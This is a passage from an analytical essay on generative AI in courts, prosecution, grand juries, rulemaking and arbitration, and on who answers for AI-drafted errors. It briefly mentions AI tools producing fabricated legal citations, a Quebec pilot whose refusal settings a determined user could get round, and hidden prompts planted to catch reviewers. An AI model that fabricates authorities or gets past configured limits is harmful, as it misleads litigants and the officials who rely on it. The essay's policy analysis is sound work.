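The Los Angeles court has a contract worth roughly $314,000 and has given the tool to six civil judges and their research attorneys. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, said they use it mostly to conduct research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, which are provisional decisions that a judge may change after hearing argument. The judge must review and edit an AI draft before it can become a tentative ruling, and the judge signs the final ruling. The court says it evaluates the tool by the standards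 it applies to clerks and research attorneys, including accurate research and sound analysis.

Officials have not described the pilot consistently. In Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI* (2026), Lawrence Riff, who supervises the court's civil judges, said "It is not true" that judges are drafting orders with generative AI and called such fears misplaced. Perhaps he was distinguishing final orders from tentative rulings. A court spokesperson told reporters that the testing uses motions that judges have already decided, although the contract also allows tests on live cases. In a letter that September, Riff (2026), *Los Angeles Superior Court*, promised that human judicial officers will always make the adjudicative decisions. Supporters of sign-off would agree with that promise, but it leaves open who will write the reasons for those decisions.

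Litigants learn very little about this. Both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs know that AI is being tested on their cases. The courts' policies require disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document, and under state rules judges are only asked to consider disclosing its use. Los Angeles judges must edit every AI draft, so it seems the court's policy would never require disclosure for a ruling from the pilot. A litigant can still appeal, but may not know to check the ruling for the particular errors that language models make.

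Voters have a little more leverage. The League of Women Voters' *Artificial Justice* suggests asking candidates for Los Angeles judgeships how they view AI in judicial decision-making and what safeguards they would support. Their answers would make their general policies public, but voters would still not know which rulings began as AI drafts.

The contract also covers possible uses in criminal cases, on motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after a conviction. At a judges' luncheon in March, two senior judges said the tool could one day assist with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence on grounds of racial bias. One judge who attended understood this to mean that the tool could produce tentative decisions on whether to deny a petition or advance it. Slayton and Klapper denied any such plan. A spokesperson later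 confirmed that the contract permits this use but said nothing had begun.

This use would rely much more on the signing judge to catch mistakes. In a civil case, lawyers for both sides read the tentative ruling and have strong reasons to look for errors. But a prisoner files a Racial Justice Act petition directly with the court, which appoints a lawyer only if the case appears to have merit. If the AI draft wrongly recommended denial and the judge signed it, the petitioner might have no lawyer to catch the error.

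Klapper accepts that his product may be biased but argues that people can test it, which he considers an advantage over humans. Before the Michigan Supreme Court hired the company, court staff compared the tool's output with the court's own work in past cases, according to Learned Hand (2025). The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but as of LAist's report it had not published the results, so a judge elsewhere would have to trust the company or repeat the tests.

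### Prosecutors and grand jurors

Prosecutors are using AI on evidence as well as on legal text. Sim Gill, the district attorney of Salt Lake County, Utah, described his office's methods in KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence* in October 2026. If five officers spend 45 minutes at an incident, their body cameras record nearly four hours of video. AI makes searchable transcripts of the recordings and identifies moments that may matter, which a lawyer then watches. The office also uses AI for legal research in closed systems, but its lawyers must read the sources themselves, and it does not use AI to write motions. Prosecutors and public defenders in Ventura County, California, also use AI, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *AI used cautiously by VC prosecutors, public defenders* (2026).

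In Salt Lake County a prosecutor still writes and signs every motion, so this use of AI is more modest than drafting. The lawyer can easily check a flagged clip by watching it, but checking the rest of the footage is harder. If the recording from the fourth officer's camera includes a remark that helps the accused, and the software transcribes it wrongly, the lawyer who signs will have verified everything the tool found without knowing what it missed. US prosecutors must disclose evidence favourable to the defence, and they can't meet that duty by checking only the passages that looked useful. A paralegal might overlook the same remark, but the prosecutor could ask the paralegal whether anyone had watched the whole recording.

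UnGovr's *Grand Jury Gavelly* describes an AI service that reviews draft reports by California's civil grand juries before publication. Jurors upload the draft, and Gavelly compares it with the CGJA style guide and the statutory requirements. It checks whether each finding is clear and includes its evidence, whether each recommendation is specific, measurable and addressed to the right agency, and whether the tone is neutral. It also flags passive sentences and suggests revisions.

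Gavelly checks text that jurors have written, so it seems to fit CGJA's guidance, which allows secure editing tools. It uses Anthropic's Claude model, and jurors would need to know where a confidential draft goes when they upload it. By banning AI drafting, CGJA rejects the view that AI may draft if a named person signs and answers for the result, at least for grand juries. The ban would apply even if twelve jurors voted for the report and the foreperson signed it.

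The jurors remain responsible for the facts, and Gavelly's listed checks do not include comparing findings with outside records. In UnGovr's sample output, one finding passes as "properly supported by evidence". A juror could easily take this to mean the finding is true, but the tool has only examined the draft. The false finding about uninspected complaints would pass if it were clearly worded and cited an interview. The judge may not catch it either. According to a 2020 guide from California Courts, unless problems arise, some judges have almost no involvement with the grand jury beyond impanelling it and approving the release of its reports.

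UnGovr's *Grand Jury Labs* also lists an idea for a companion tool that would give agencies a template for their replies and check each completed reply against the statute. A report and the county's reply could then both pass their compliance checks before anyone opened the complaint files.

### Regulations, laws and arbitration awards

Some governments want to use this approach to draft rules that bind everyone. *Government by AI?* (ProPublica, 2026) reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. A presenter told staff that the model could do most of the writing, leaving them to check and correct it. According to the report, the department's general counsel wanted rules quickly and was content for them to be good enough rather than perfect.

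The secretary of transportation, or the head of an agency within the department, would still sign each rule. Department lawyers and engineers would have to check that the rule stays within the statute and that its technical claims are right, and they would have to answer significant public comments. This sign-off is demanding because US courts have judged agencies since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) by the reasons they gave when they acted, and an agency's lawyers cannot defend a rule later by offering better ones. If a model wrote the explanation and officials only skimmed it, the agency would have to defend in court reasons that none of its officials had held.

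The United Arab Emirates has announced a broader plan to use AI to help write new laws and to review and amend existing ones, the Financial Times reported in *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (2025). A new cabinet unit, the Regulatory Intelligence Office, would oversee the work, and the government expected lawmaking to become 70% faster. The cabinet would still approve bills, and the president would still issue the laws. Ministers would presumably have to check whether a proposed amendment conflicts with other laws and whether they want its effects. They would have fewer outside critics to help them than the US department has, because the country's Federal National Council is largely advisory and voters do not choose the government.

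The American Arbitration Association has gone further than the California courts by letting AI propose the result as well as the text. In September 2025 it announced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely on documents, and the service opened that November. The system analyses the claims and evidence, recommends an outcome and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues it under their own name.

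This is easier to defend than an undisclosed AI draft in a public court, because both parties know about the AI and choose to use it. The human arbitrator has more to check than an editor would, including whether the draft interprets the contract correctly, accounts for every document and reaches the right result. The review also matters more than a trial judge's would, because US courts ordinarily can't set aside an arbitration award for a mistake of fact or law, only for reasons such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. If the arbitrator approves a draft based on a misread invoice, the losing party will probably have to pay.

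## The view that some judgments must stay human

In April 2026, a Quebec judge annulled an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator appeared to have left the reasoning to AI. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), a care home had claimed about $1.2 million from a health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the home missed a 90-day deadline, and the only legal authorities he cited were fabricated. Judge Martin Sheehan of Quebec's Superior Court had no power to review the merits, and the arbitrator may have reached the right result, since an earlier appeal ruling had enforced a similar deadline. Sheehan still ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator because they were entitled to a decision by the person they had picked.

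Supporters of sign-off could accept this outcome, since the arbitrator had evidently not checked what he signed. Others go further and think some judgments must stay human even if the AI draft is accurate and a careful person signs it. Some argue that working out the reasons is part of deciding. Others argue that a person should be judged by someone who could be in the same position, or that law gets its authority from people taking part in it.

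### What Quebec's judges may and may not do

The clearest rule of this kind also comes from Quebec. On 31 August 2026, the heads of the province's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts signed common guidelines for judges, the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. In a press release from the same body, *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the four chief judges said that generative AI cannot do the work of judging, "même en partie" (even in part). According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), a newspaper report in March that a judge's decision cited nonexistent cases added urgency.

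The table sets the uses that the guidelines allow, under strict conditions, beside the forbidden uses closest to them.

| A judge may consider using AI to | A judge should not use AI to |
|---|---|
| correct, rephrase or translate the judge's own text, except a draft judgment | draft any of the analysis, reasons or orders in a decision |
| build a chronology from facts the judge has already identified | analyse the facts or decide which are relevant |
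| summarise testimony or a document in purely descriptive terms | assess evidence or a witness's credibility |
| find information in a specific document | seek outside information that could affect the decision and that the parties have not debated |
| do administrative tasks unrelated to judicial reasoning | carry out legal reasoning or determine the outcome |

The guidelines distinguish descriptive selection (reporting what someone said and in what order) from normative selection (deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible). AI may help only with descriptive selection. The judge must check all AI output against the source, remains fully responsible for the decision, and may not blame the tool for an error. The courts therefore accept the principle behind sign-off but do not think it is enough.

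The guidelines say that no judge may delegate any part of a decision, but they are presented as recommendations and set no penalty. Oddly, a judge may not ask AI to correct the grammar of a draft judgment but may verify and use a descriptive passage that AI wrote, apparently even in the background section of a ruling. The ban on correcting drafts seems to be about confidentiality, since the courts have no approved secure tool. It could end once they get one, but the ban on using AI to draft reasons rests on a belief about what judging is.

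The Council of Europe is less strict. Its guidelines guarantee access to a human judge and say that AI output is never binding. But they also call for transparency about which parts of a decision AI helped with, which implies that AI will sometimes help.

### Finding out that the reasons do not work

Sheehan's ruling gives a practical version of the argument from reasons. He quoted the Quebec Court of Appeal's observation that people who decide cases often discover that a first impression was wrong when they try to justify it. The Supreme Court of Canada had said in *Baker* (1999) that writing reasons can in itself lead to a better decision. Suppose a judge means to rule against a tenant but cannot write a convincing paragraph about the tenant's rent receipt. That difficulty suggests the ruling may be wrong, and the judge can still change it. If a model wrote the paragraph, it would probably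 produce something plausible, and the judge might never notice the difficulty.

On this version of the view, the person writing the reasons must be able to find out when those reasons fail. The reasons can come after a first impression, since judges often work that way too.

Another version of this view does not depend on humans producing better results. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, says that people often grant a judicial opinion full authority only if the deciding court itself offered an adequate justification, even if a party or an outside commentator could have supplied one. Sheehan also quoted this passage. But Re notes that clerks draft the vast majority of US opinions and that judges borrow from lawyers' briefs, often without saying so. He calls such texts "ratified rationalizations", meaning that someone else wrote the justification and the judge endorsed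 it afterwards.

If judges can adopt a clerk's reasons, it is hard to see why they could never adopt a model's. Sheehan answers that decision-makers may use researchers, clerks, translation aids and advice from colleagues, provided they remain responsible for the writing and nobody else takes it over. He added that an award might survive if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a minor issue. His ruling therefore prohibits handing over the writing of reasons but does not ban every generated sentence.

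The order in which the judge and the model do their work matters. Colin Birss, a judge on the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, said in 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put its paragraph into a judgment. He said he already knew the answer and had been about to write the same thing. If so, he had his reasons before the model wrote them down, although Quebec's guidelines would still advise against using ChatGPT this way.

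Nevada, by contrast, planned to have AI read the transcript and evidence from appeals over unemployment benefits, recommend a result and supply the analysis. A human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. If the referee disagreed with the AI, the department would investigate, but the published description mentions no investigation when they agreed. A referee could hardly read a hearing transcript in five minutes, so the reasons would be the referee's only because the referee had signed them. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, warns that guarantees of explanation and human oversight may remain largely formal if people cannot effectively scrutinise the output.

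### Where drafting ends and reasoning begins

A critic of the Quebec guidelines could say that nobody can separate drafting from reasoning as neatly as they require. A one-page summary of two hours of testimony must leave most of it out. If the witness mentioned once that the back door was unlocked, the summary should include the remark only if it matters, and the guidelines leave it to the judge to decide what matters. The judge could catch the omission by listening to the whole recording, but then the summary would have saved little time.

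Revising language can cause the same problem. If a tool changes "the witness was evasive" to "the witness was not credible", the sentence may read better, but it now contains a finding the judge did not make.

The Superior Court of Québec had tried to build this separation into software before the guidelines appeared. Its *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a trial in which 22 volunteer judges had access to nine specialised AI tools between December 2025 and March 2026. The court configured the tools to refuse to draft judgments, interpret legal texts, give legal opinions or summarise long texts, but the project team acknowledged that a determined user could get round these instructions.

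Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 17 had used the tools to revise or reword text and six to summarise it. Sixteen agreed that the tools were useful without undermining their autonomy or judgment, and nobody reported that AI had influenced a decision. These answers are mildly reassuring, but the judges had volunteered, there was no control group, and people do not always notice when a suggested wording has changed their mind. Several judges said that the tool's wording was sometimes better than their own, and because judges tend to accept wording they like, they could miss a change in meaning.

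The two tasks are hard to separate, but this does not refute the argument from reasons, because it could equally support a stricter ban that also covers summaries and rewording. However, such a ban would treat generated text itself as the problem, and the Birss example suggests that a judge who has already done the analysis loses little by letting a model phrase it.

It is therefore better to regulate the order in which judges work than the text they produce, though the order is harder for outsiders to see. The guidelines include an optional checklist where judges can indicate whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. Such a record would be good evidence that the reasons were the judge's own. But judges do not have to keep one, and a losing party probably could not see it because deliberations are secret.

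### Someone who could be in the same position

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give a reason to keep human judgment even if machines decide more accurately. They think that in a democracy, people who judge and people who are judged should in principle be able to change places. They therefore say the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it also has robot defendants. A human juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could face a similar jury next year, which a program could not.

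In practice, judges and jurors are often unlikely to change places with the people they judge. A well-paid judge is unlikely ever to face eviction, and a juror who has never been poor may find it hard to imagine stealing food. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that the same law still applies to everyone in the courtroom, and that unrepresentative juries are a reason to choose jurors better.

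Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) raises a more serious objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He thinks judges' ability to change places with defendants serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. For example, it may discourage people from imposing harsh rules because they could face those rules themselves. An AI judge has no liberty or property to protect, and the legislators who write its rules could still end up as defendants. If role reversal is only a means of keeping judges fair, a fair AI judge would not need it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think role reversal matters in itself, and testing an AI judge's accuracy could not settle that disagreement.

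In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez connect role reversal with mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. A court could program software to shorten the sentence of anyone who shows remorse, but the defendant would then get what the rule provides. Mercy seems to require someone who could impose the full punishment and chooses not to.

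The same capacity can also make judges unfair. The judges in the war crimes experiment favoured the more sympathetic defendant, which could be seen as mercy or as bias. A legal system could limit this unfairness by allowing mercy in sentencing and pardons but applying rules strictly when deciding guilt. The argument from mercy would then support keeping humans in sentencing much more strongly than in fact-finding.

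### Taking part in the law

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI systems should follow the law, says that legal rules ideally come from transparent, publicly accountable processes that a political community recognises as legitimate. The argument from participation extends this ideal to how the rules are applied. A law that requires "reasonable" care doesn't specify whether a shopkeeper should have cleared an icy pavement by eight in the morning. When a jury of local residents decides, they settle a question that the legislature left open.

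One objection is that the public would take part in the decision to automate if voters and their representatives adopted AI judges through the constitutional amendments that Volokh thinks necessary. But a single vote would not replace continuing involvement, much as an absent grand juror cannot join a discussion by proxy. The argument from participation is weakened by how few people sit on juries, and it supports keeping human judges less than keeping jurors, because a judge appointed for life is not an ordinary citizen taking part.

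Automation could also change what the public wants from courts. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Re and Solow-Niederman distinguish "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from "codified justice", which favours standardisation. AI courts would be efficient and would at least appear impartial, so people might come to value consistency more and discretion less. That shift would make AI courts even more appealing. Re and Solow-Niederman expect the greatest effect in areas such as criminal justice and appeals, where people now often consider discretion most important.

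This makes it harder to test whether AI should replace judges. Volokh's panel of retired judges would assess the program by standards they learned in human courts. A panel chosen after thirty years of AI rulings might prefer the program's style because it was familiar. Surveys of public trust have the same limitation because they record only current expectations. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the preference for human decisions may eventually give way to demands for AI decisions. That might happen because people had seen AI work well, or because they had forgotten the purpose of discretion.

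### Huq's case against a general right

Many governments have endorsed some right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those whose guidelines would have a person with final authority review important AI decisions. This requirement is weaker than Quebec's, because a machine could still decide first and write the reasons.

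Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that such a right lacks a general justification. He considers several possible grounds, including people's interest in participating and in receiving reasons, and finds each inadequate. He would rather give people a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

His position is strongest when a human decision would leave people worse off. Suppose a well-tested system could identify a hundred more defendants for release before trial without increasing crime. An unwaivable right to a human decision would keep those hundred people in jail. The unreliability of human judges, illustrated by the car accident experiment, also supports his position. Solove and Matsumi (2023) reply in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that arguments from human error overlook the emotional and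 moral side of decisions about people. They are right that accuracy tests leave this out, but that does not show that human judges handle it well.

Huq's objection weakens some of the arguments more than others. If the purpose of writing reasons is to catch mistakes, written reasons would matter much less with a system that reliably made fewer mistakes. The role-reversal argument is harder to dismiss, because a better result does not satisfy someone who cares who judged them. But a defendant might care more about the result. An innocent person would have good reason to choose a program that made fewer wrongful convictions than juries, and could do so if defendants were allowed to waive the right to a human decision. The choice would have to be real, though. If courts made people wait two years for a human judge and two days for a machine, most would probably waive the right.

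Huq argues against a general right, so his objection does not rule out narrower rules. Quebec's guidelines apply only to judges and give litigants no right to enforce them.

### Reports that decide nobody's case

Not all of these arguments apply to policy reports, which do not convict anyone or award damages. Re considers courts unusual because they act largely through their published justifications, and much of a precedent's content comes from the reasons given for it. Legislators and presidents mostly issue directives or soundbites. Agencies are closer to courts, since their rules can fail if they are poorly explained. A commissioned review gives its readers only analysis and advice, with no order attached.

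The argument that writing exposes mistakes applies almost unchanged to reports. Someone who has to write that a county department closed hundreds of complaints without inspecting anything will probably want to see the inspection log first, while a juror who receives that sentence already written has less reason to ask for the log.

The kind of claim determines whether the reasons must be the author's own. If a review says that a bridge has a cracked beam, engineers can check the beam, so it hardly matters who first noticed the crack. If the review says that the county should repair the bridge before building a clinic, the county may have wanted the judgment of the people it appointed, just as the parties in Quebec wanted the judgment of the arbitrator they had chosen.

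Role reversal is barely relevant to most reports, because nobody is on trial. Consultants seldom live under the policies they recommend, and few people think this makes their reports illegitimate. A civil grand jury is a partial exception, because it may criticise a named official who cannot cross-examine anyone or appeal, and because the jurors are residents who use the services they investigate.

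The argument from participation also applies to civil grand juries, perhaps more strongly than to judges. California asks panels of residents to inspect local government and report on it, though it could have left this work entirely to professional auditors. If AI did the panels' work, the county might get a more accurate report, but the residents would not have examined their own government. A ministry that hires a consulting firm is paying for expertise, so it has no such reason to object to an AI draft. It would still want to know whether the firm had checked the work and who would pay if the report was wrong.

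## The view that institutions and developers must answer

Critics of sign-off agree that someone must answer for an official document, but they think a signature often singles out the wrong person. The signer is usually the last to handle the text. Other people built the tool, chose it, decided how many drafts the signer would review in a day, and kept the money this saved, but only the signer's name is on the document when a mistake is found.

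Companies that sell AI tools often write contracts that hold users responsible for the tools' errors. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, cite the terms of several AI legal services, including DoNotPay. Many providers call their product "legal information" or "self-help", tell users to consult a lawyer, and make them solely liable for errors. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with earlier technological disasters, gives a medical example. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines, the nurse who now has to catch its mistakes gets the blame.

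Developers cannot easily claim that such mistakes surprise them. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that fabricated citations are a foreseeable result of how language models work. The paper's mathematical model is too simple to be strong evidence about any commercial product, but the conclusion hardly depends on it, because lawyers have been filing briefs that cite invented cases for years. For now, the lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its contents, though the paper suggests that courts may allow claims against the vendor in future.

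### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) presents the philosophical version of this argument. It holds that a person is fairly responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible if the machine behaves as its operating manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. But no manual can fully describe how a learning machine will behave, so perhaps neither of them had enough control to be fairly blamed. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

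Suppose a clerk in a benefits office receives 60 AI-drafted decision letters in a seven-hour day, which leaves seven minutes for each. Checking a letter properly against the file takes 20 minutes. One letter refuses a claim on the grounds that the claimant missed an appointment, but she had attended it. The developer could not have predicted that particular error, and the clerk had no time to open the appointment record.

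The office could give the clerk more time, but at twenty minutes a letter the clerk would finish 21 a day, and the office might do nearly as well without AI. Matthias described a similar problem with a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. A rule that an expert must confirm every diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose, because a clinic with an expert would not need it.

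Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe the same problem among programmers who approve AI-written code. They call the rate at which decisions arrive G, and the rate at which a person can properly verify them H. In the benefits office, G is 60 a day and H is 21. When G is far above H, approval becomes a ritual, and nobody has both the authority to approve a decision and the capacity to understand it. They expect extra automated checks to make this worse, because busy reviewers will look at the check marks instead of the original material. They offer an argument rather than data, and they do not estimate how far G must exceed H before review stops working.

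They propose making someone responsible for a whole batch of decisions or for the system that produces them. In the benefits office, a manager would answer for sending one clerk 60 letters a day. This seems right, but the claimant would still need someone to explain her own letter.

Some philosophers think the gap can be closed, or that it never existed. Gong (2025) would assign responsibility primarily to people who voluntarily did something that made the situation uncontrollable and who expected to benefit from it. A manager who set the quota to save on staff would be one such person. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but he would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck, and the parents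 can demand an account from him. Kiener concludes that people must answer for harm they caused if they had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they took all reasonable care.

Kiener's position fits accountability in Bovens's sense, because a forum can ask for an explanation before it knows who was at fault. The clerk might truthfully reply that she had seven minutes. That would not excuse the letter, but it would give the forum a reason to question the manager next.

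### The moral crumple zone

People often blame someone even when nobody had enough control to deserve it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As a "moral crumple zone", the operator takes the blame and so protects the technological system.

Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators relied on another reading, which was misleading. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Even so, headlines blamed human error. Elish finds much the same pattern in the coverage of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot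 handed control to the crew. US aviation rules make the pilot directly responsible for an aircraft, although software now does much of the flying.

A planning official could end up in this position too. Suppose a city buys an AI tool because the vendor promises 40 permit refusals an afternoon. The official has one afternoon to approve 40 of the tool's drafts before a legal deadline, and one of them relies on a repealed bylaw. The city announces, correctly, that she failed to follow its verification procedure, but does not mention why it bought the tool.

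The label does not fit everyone who signs. A judge who chose to use a chatbot, set his own timetable and never opened the cases it cited had plenty of control. Operators do not always take the blame, either. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators probably face the greatest risk of blame in the first few days after an error, before anyone has investigated.

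Experiments give some support to the idea that blame shifts towards the human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report four studies in which about 1,800 people imagined a mistake by a two-member team at a bank, such as discrimination against loan applicants. Participants rated the human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. The cases were hypothetical and all set in banking, and the two-member team left out the vendor and the employer.

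In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had participants oversee an AI system that limited them to one, two, four or six possible interventions. The number of options did not change how responsible participants considered the developer. People may therefore need prompting to look beyond the operator, which is a reason to decide in advance who must answer.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who handles 300 proposals a day from an AI agent. It treats human oversight under the EU's AI Act as a safeguard that the organisation must provide, and argues that the organisation remains accountable under data protection law even when the reviewer approves a proposal. According to the book, however, no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation and its reviewer.

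### Owning the judgment

Three recent proposals would divide responsibility differently, and the false finding about uninspected complaints is a good test of them. Suppose an inquiry has established how the error happened. The court that convenes the grand jury had licensed a drafting tool from a small vendor, which built it on a large AI company's model. A juror uploaded the department's complaint log and asked for findings. The "inspected" column was blank for hundreds of complaints because inspectors record their visits in a separate system. The AI company knew from its tests that the model sometimes treats a blank entry as proof that nothing happened, and the vendor had instructed the model to write firmly and leave out caveats. The jurors had two days to check the draft, and nobody asked the department for its inspection records.

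Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, thinks institutions put too much weight on whether someone used AI. A peer reviewer who asks a model to polish criticisms they understand would tick the same disclosure box as one who submits a model's objections without being able to defend them. Ye calls the second reviewer's objections "unowned judgment". The organisers of ICML, a machine learning conference, used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who broke a ban on AI, but detecting AI use could not show whether a reviewer could defend the review.

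Ye proposes checkpoints for the most important judgments. At each one, a person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for any corrections. Institutions should also record what the AI did, since correcting grammar is different from recommending a decision, and should let people disclose this without an automatic penalty. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists hid their use of AI because colleagues might think them lazy.

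On this approach, the grand jury is responsible for the false finding because it adopted the claim. It would be just as responsible if the tool had only suggested the idea and a juror had typed every word. A checkpoint might have prevented the error, because a juror asked for evidence that nobody inspected would have found only an empty column. But a juror could take ownership of the judgment and still be wrong, by sincerely believing that a blank means no inspection and defending that belief in front of the whole panel.

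Ye's workshop paper is about peer review and journalism, and its proposal would need additions to work for a county. Someone must be able to correct the report after its release, which a grand jury apparently cannot do. The proposal also does little about the vendor's instruction to omit caveats. If each juror had to take responsibility for fifteen findings after two days of checking, the checkpoint would create another moral crumple zone.

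### Layers of human decisions

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, starts with the people who made the system. Every machine learning system has an objective that a human chose before training began, and further human decisions shape it at each later stage. Hilbert, who discloses having given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, sorts these decisions into five layers. In the county case they would look like this:

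| Layer | Who acts | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | AI company | Chose to reward answers that people rate highly |
| 1. Training | AI company | Released a model that it knew could misread blank entries |
| 2. Deployment | Vendor and court | The vendor told the model to omit caveats, and the court licensed the tool |
| 3. Use | Juror | Uploaded an incomplete log and asked for findings |
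| 4. Continuing care | Jury | Adopted the finding without requesting the inspection records |

Hilbert then asks three questions that courts already use. The first, attribution, is whether a decision was the party's own and what the party knew or should have known. The second, causation, is whether the decision contributed to a foreseeable kind of harm. The third, apportionment, is how to divide responsibility given the first two answers.

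Hilbert argues that unpredictable output is no excuse by comparing a model to a die. The maker of a fair die cannot know the result of each throw, but can foresee that the same number will occasionally come up five times in a row, and can warn buyers if that would be dangerous. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. The AI company did not choose the sentence about the complaints, but it could foresee errors of that kind.

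The vendor would probably bear the largest share of responsibility, because its instruction made this error more likely and removed the warning that might have exposed it. The AI company's share would depend on whether it had told the vendor about blank entries. The jury would bear some responsibility for not checking, and the court perhaps a little for choosing the tool.

Of the three proposals, only this one covers everyone who contributed. However, human decisions lie behind almost anything a machine does, so tracing them does not rule anyone out. Whether a contribution was serious or trivial depends mostly on what was foreseeable, and people can disagree about that. The county also would not normally know what the vendor had told the model. Hilbert suggests that when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, courts should presume it defective unless the company shows that it took adequate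 care.

A court also needs a claim before it can consider these questions. If the false finding names no one, section 930 does not help the department, which would need another ground for suing the companies or a regulator willing to investigate them.

### Putting a price on errors

Amir and colleagues focus less on fault and propose that companies buy liability insurance before selling AI legal services to the public. Insurers would set acceptable error rates for each kind of task, audit samples of the output, and charge unreliable providers more. For instance, if an AI error led a court to dismiss a $5,000 small claim, the insurer might pay the user the full $5,000 and recover a $1,000 deductible from the provider.

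They prefer this to lawsuits because people who rely on cheap AI advice can rarely afford to sue, and a start-up with thousands of customers may not have enough money to compensate them. They also prefer it to compulsory human review because review adds costs and tired lawyers may do it badly. Insurers would begin with errors that are easy to verify, such as missed filing deadlines. Matthias, too, noted that societies use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

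Insurance with a deductible gives the provider a financial incentive to reduce errors. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 documents a year and one in a thousand causes a $5,000 loss. With a $1,000 deductible, the insurer pays $4,000 on each of the ten claims, so the annual premium must be at least $40,000, and the provider pays another $10,000 in deductibles. If the provider halved its error rate and the premium fell in proportion, it would save $25,000 a year.

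Amir and colleagues designed the scheme for users who lose money directly, so it fits the grand jury poorly. If the finding named the head of the department, who then sued the jurors and won, a broad enough policy could cover the damages, and the vendor would pay the deductible and a higher premium. If the finding named nobody, there might be no insured loss, only weeks of staff time and some damage to the department's reputation. The county already does part of an insurer's job by indemnifying grand jurors, but it cannot charge a careless vendor more.

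Insurance identifies who will pay but usually doesn't settle who will explain what went wrong. An insurer could act as a kind of forum, because it can question the vendor about the missing caveats and raise the premium if the answer is poor. But it would probably do this in private, so neither the county nor the public would hear the answer.

### Too many people to ask

The usual objection to spreading responsibility is that everyone can then blame someone else. In the county case, the jurors could blame the tool, the vendor could cite its terms of service, the AI company could say the vendor misused its model, and the court could say it does not write the jury's reports. Each reply would be partly true. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap in AI reduces either to this familiar problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible as groups.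 Kiener admits that an abundance of responsible people is hard to deal with in practice.

One answer is to choose a lead institution in advance. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2020), a study for the European Parliament, recommended strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, for whoever is best able to control and manage the risk. That party would be the "single entry point for litigation". For high-risk systems, Bertolini's 2025 study of the same name again proposes a single responsible operator. A victim could make a claim without first reconstructing five layers of decisions, and the operator could use its contracts to recover money from the other parties.

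When a government commissions a report, the lead institution is easy to identify because the consulting firm answers to its client whichever AI model it used. Deloitte, for example, refunded part of its fee in Australia. A lead institution is harder to identify for a grand jury. The vendor is best placed to control the tool but has no standing to explain a public finding. If the court explained the finding instead, it would be answering for a body that is supposed to be independent.

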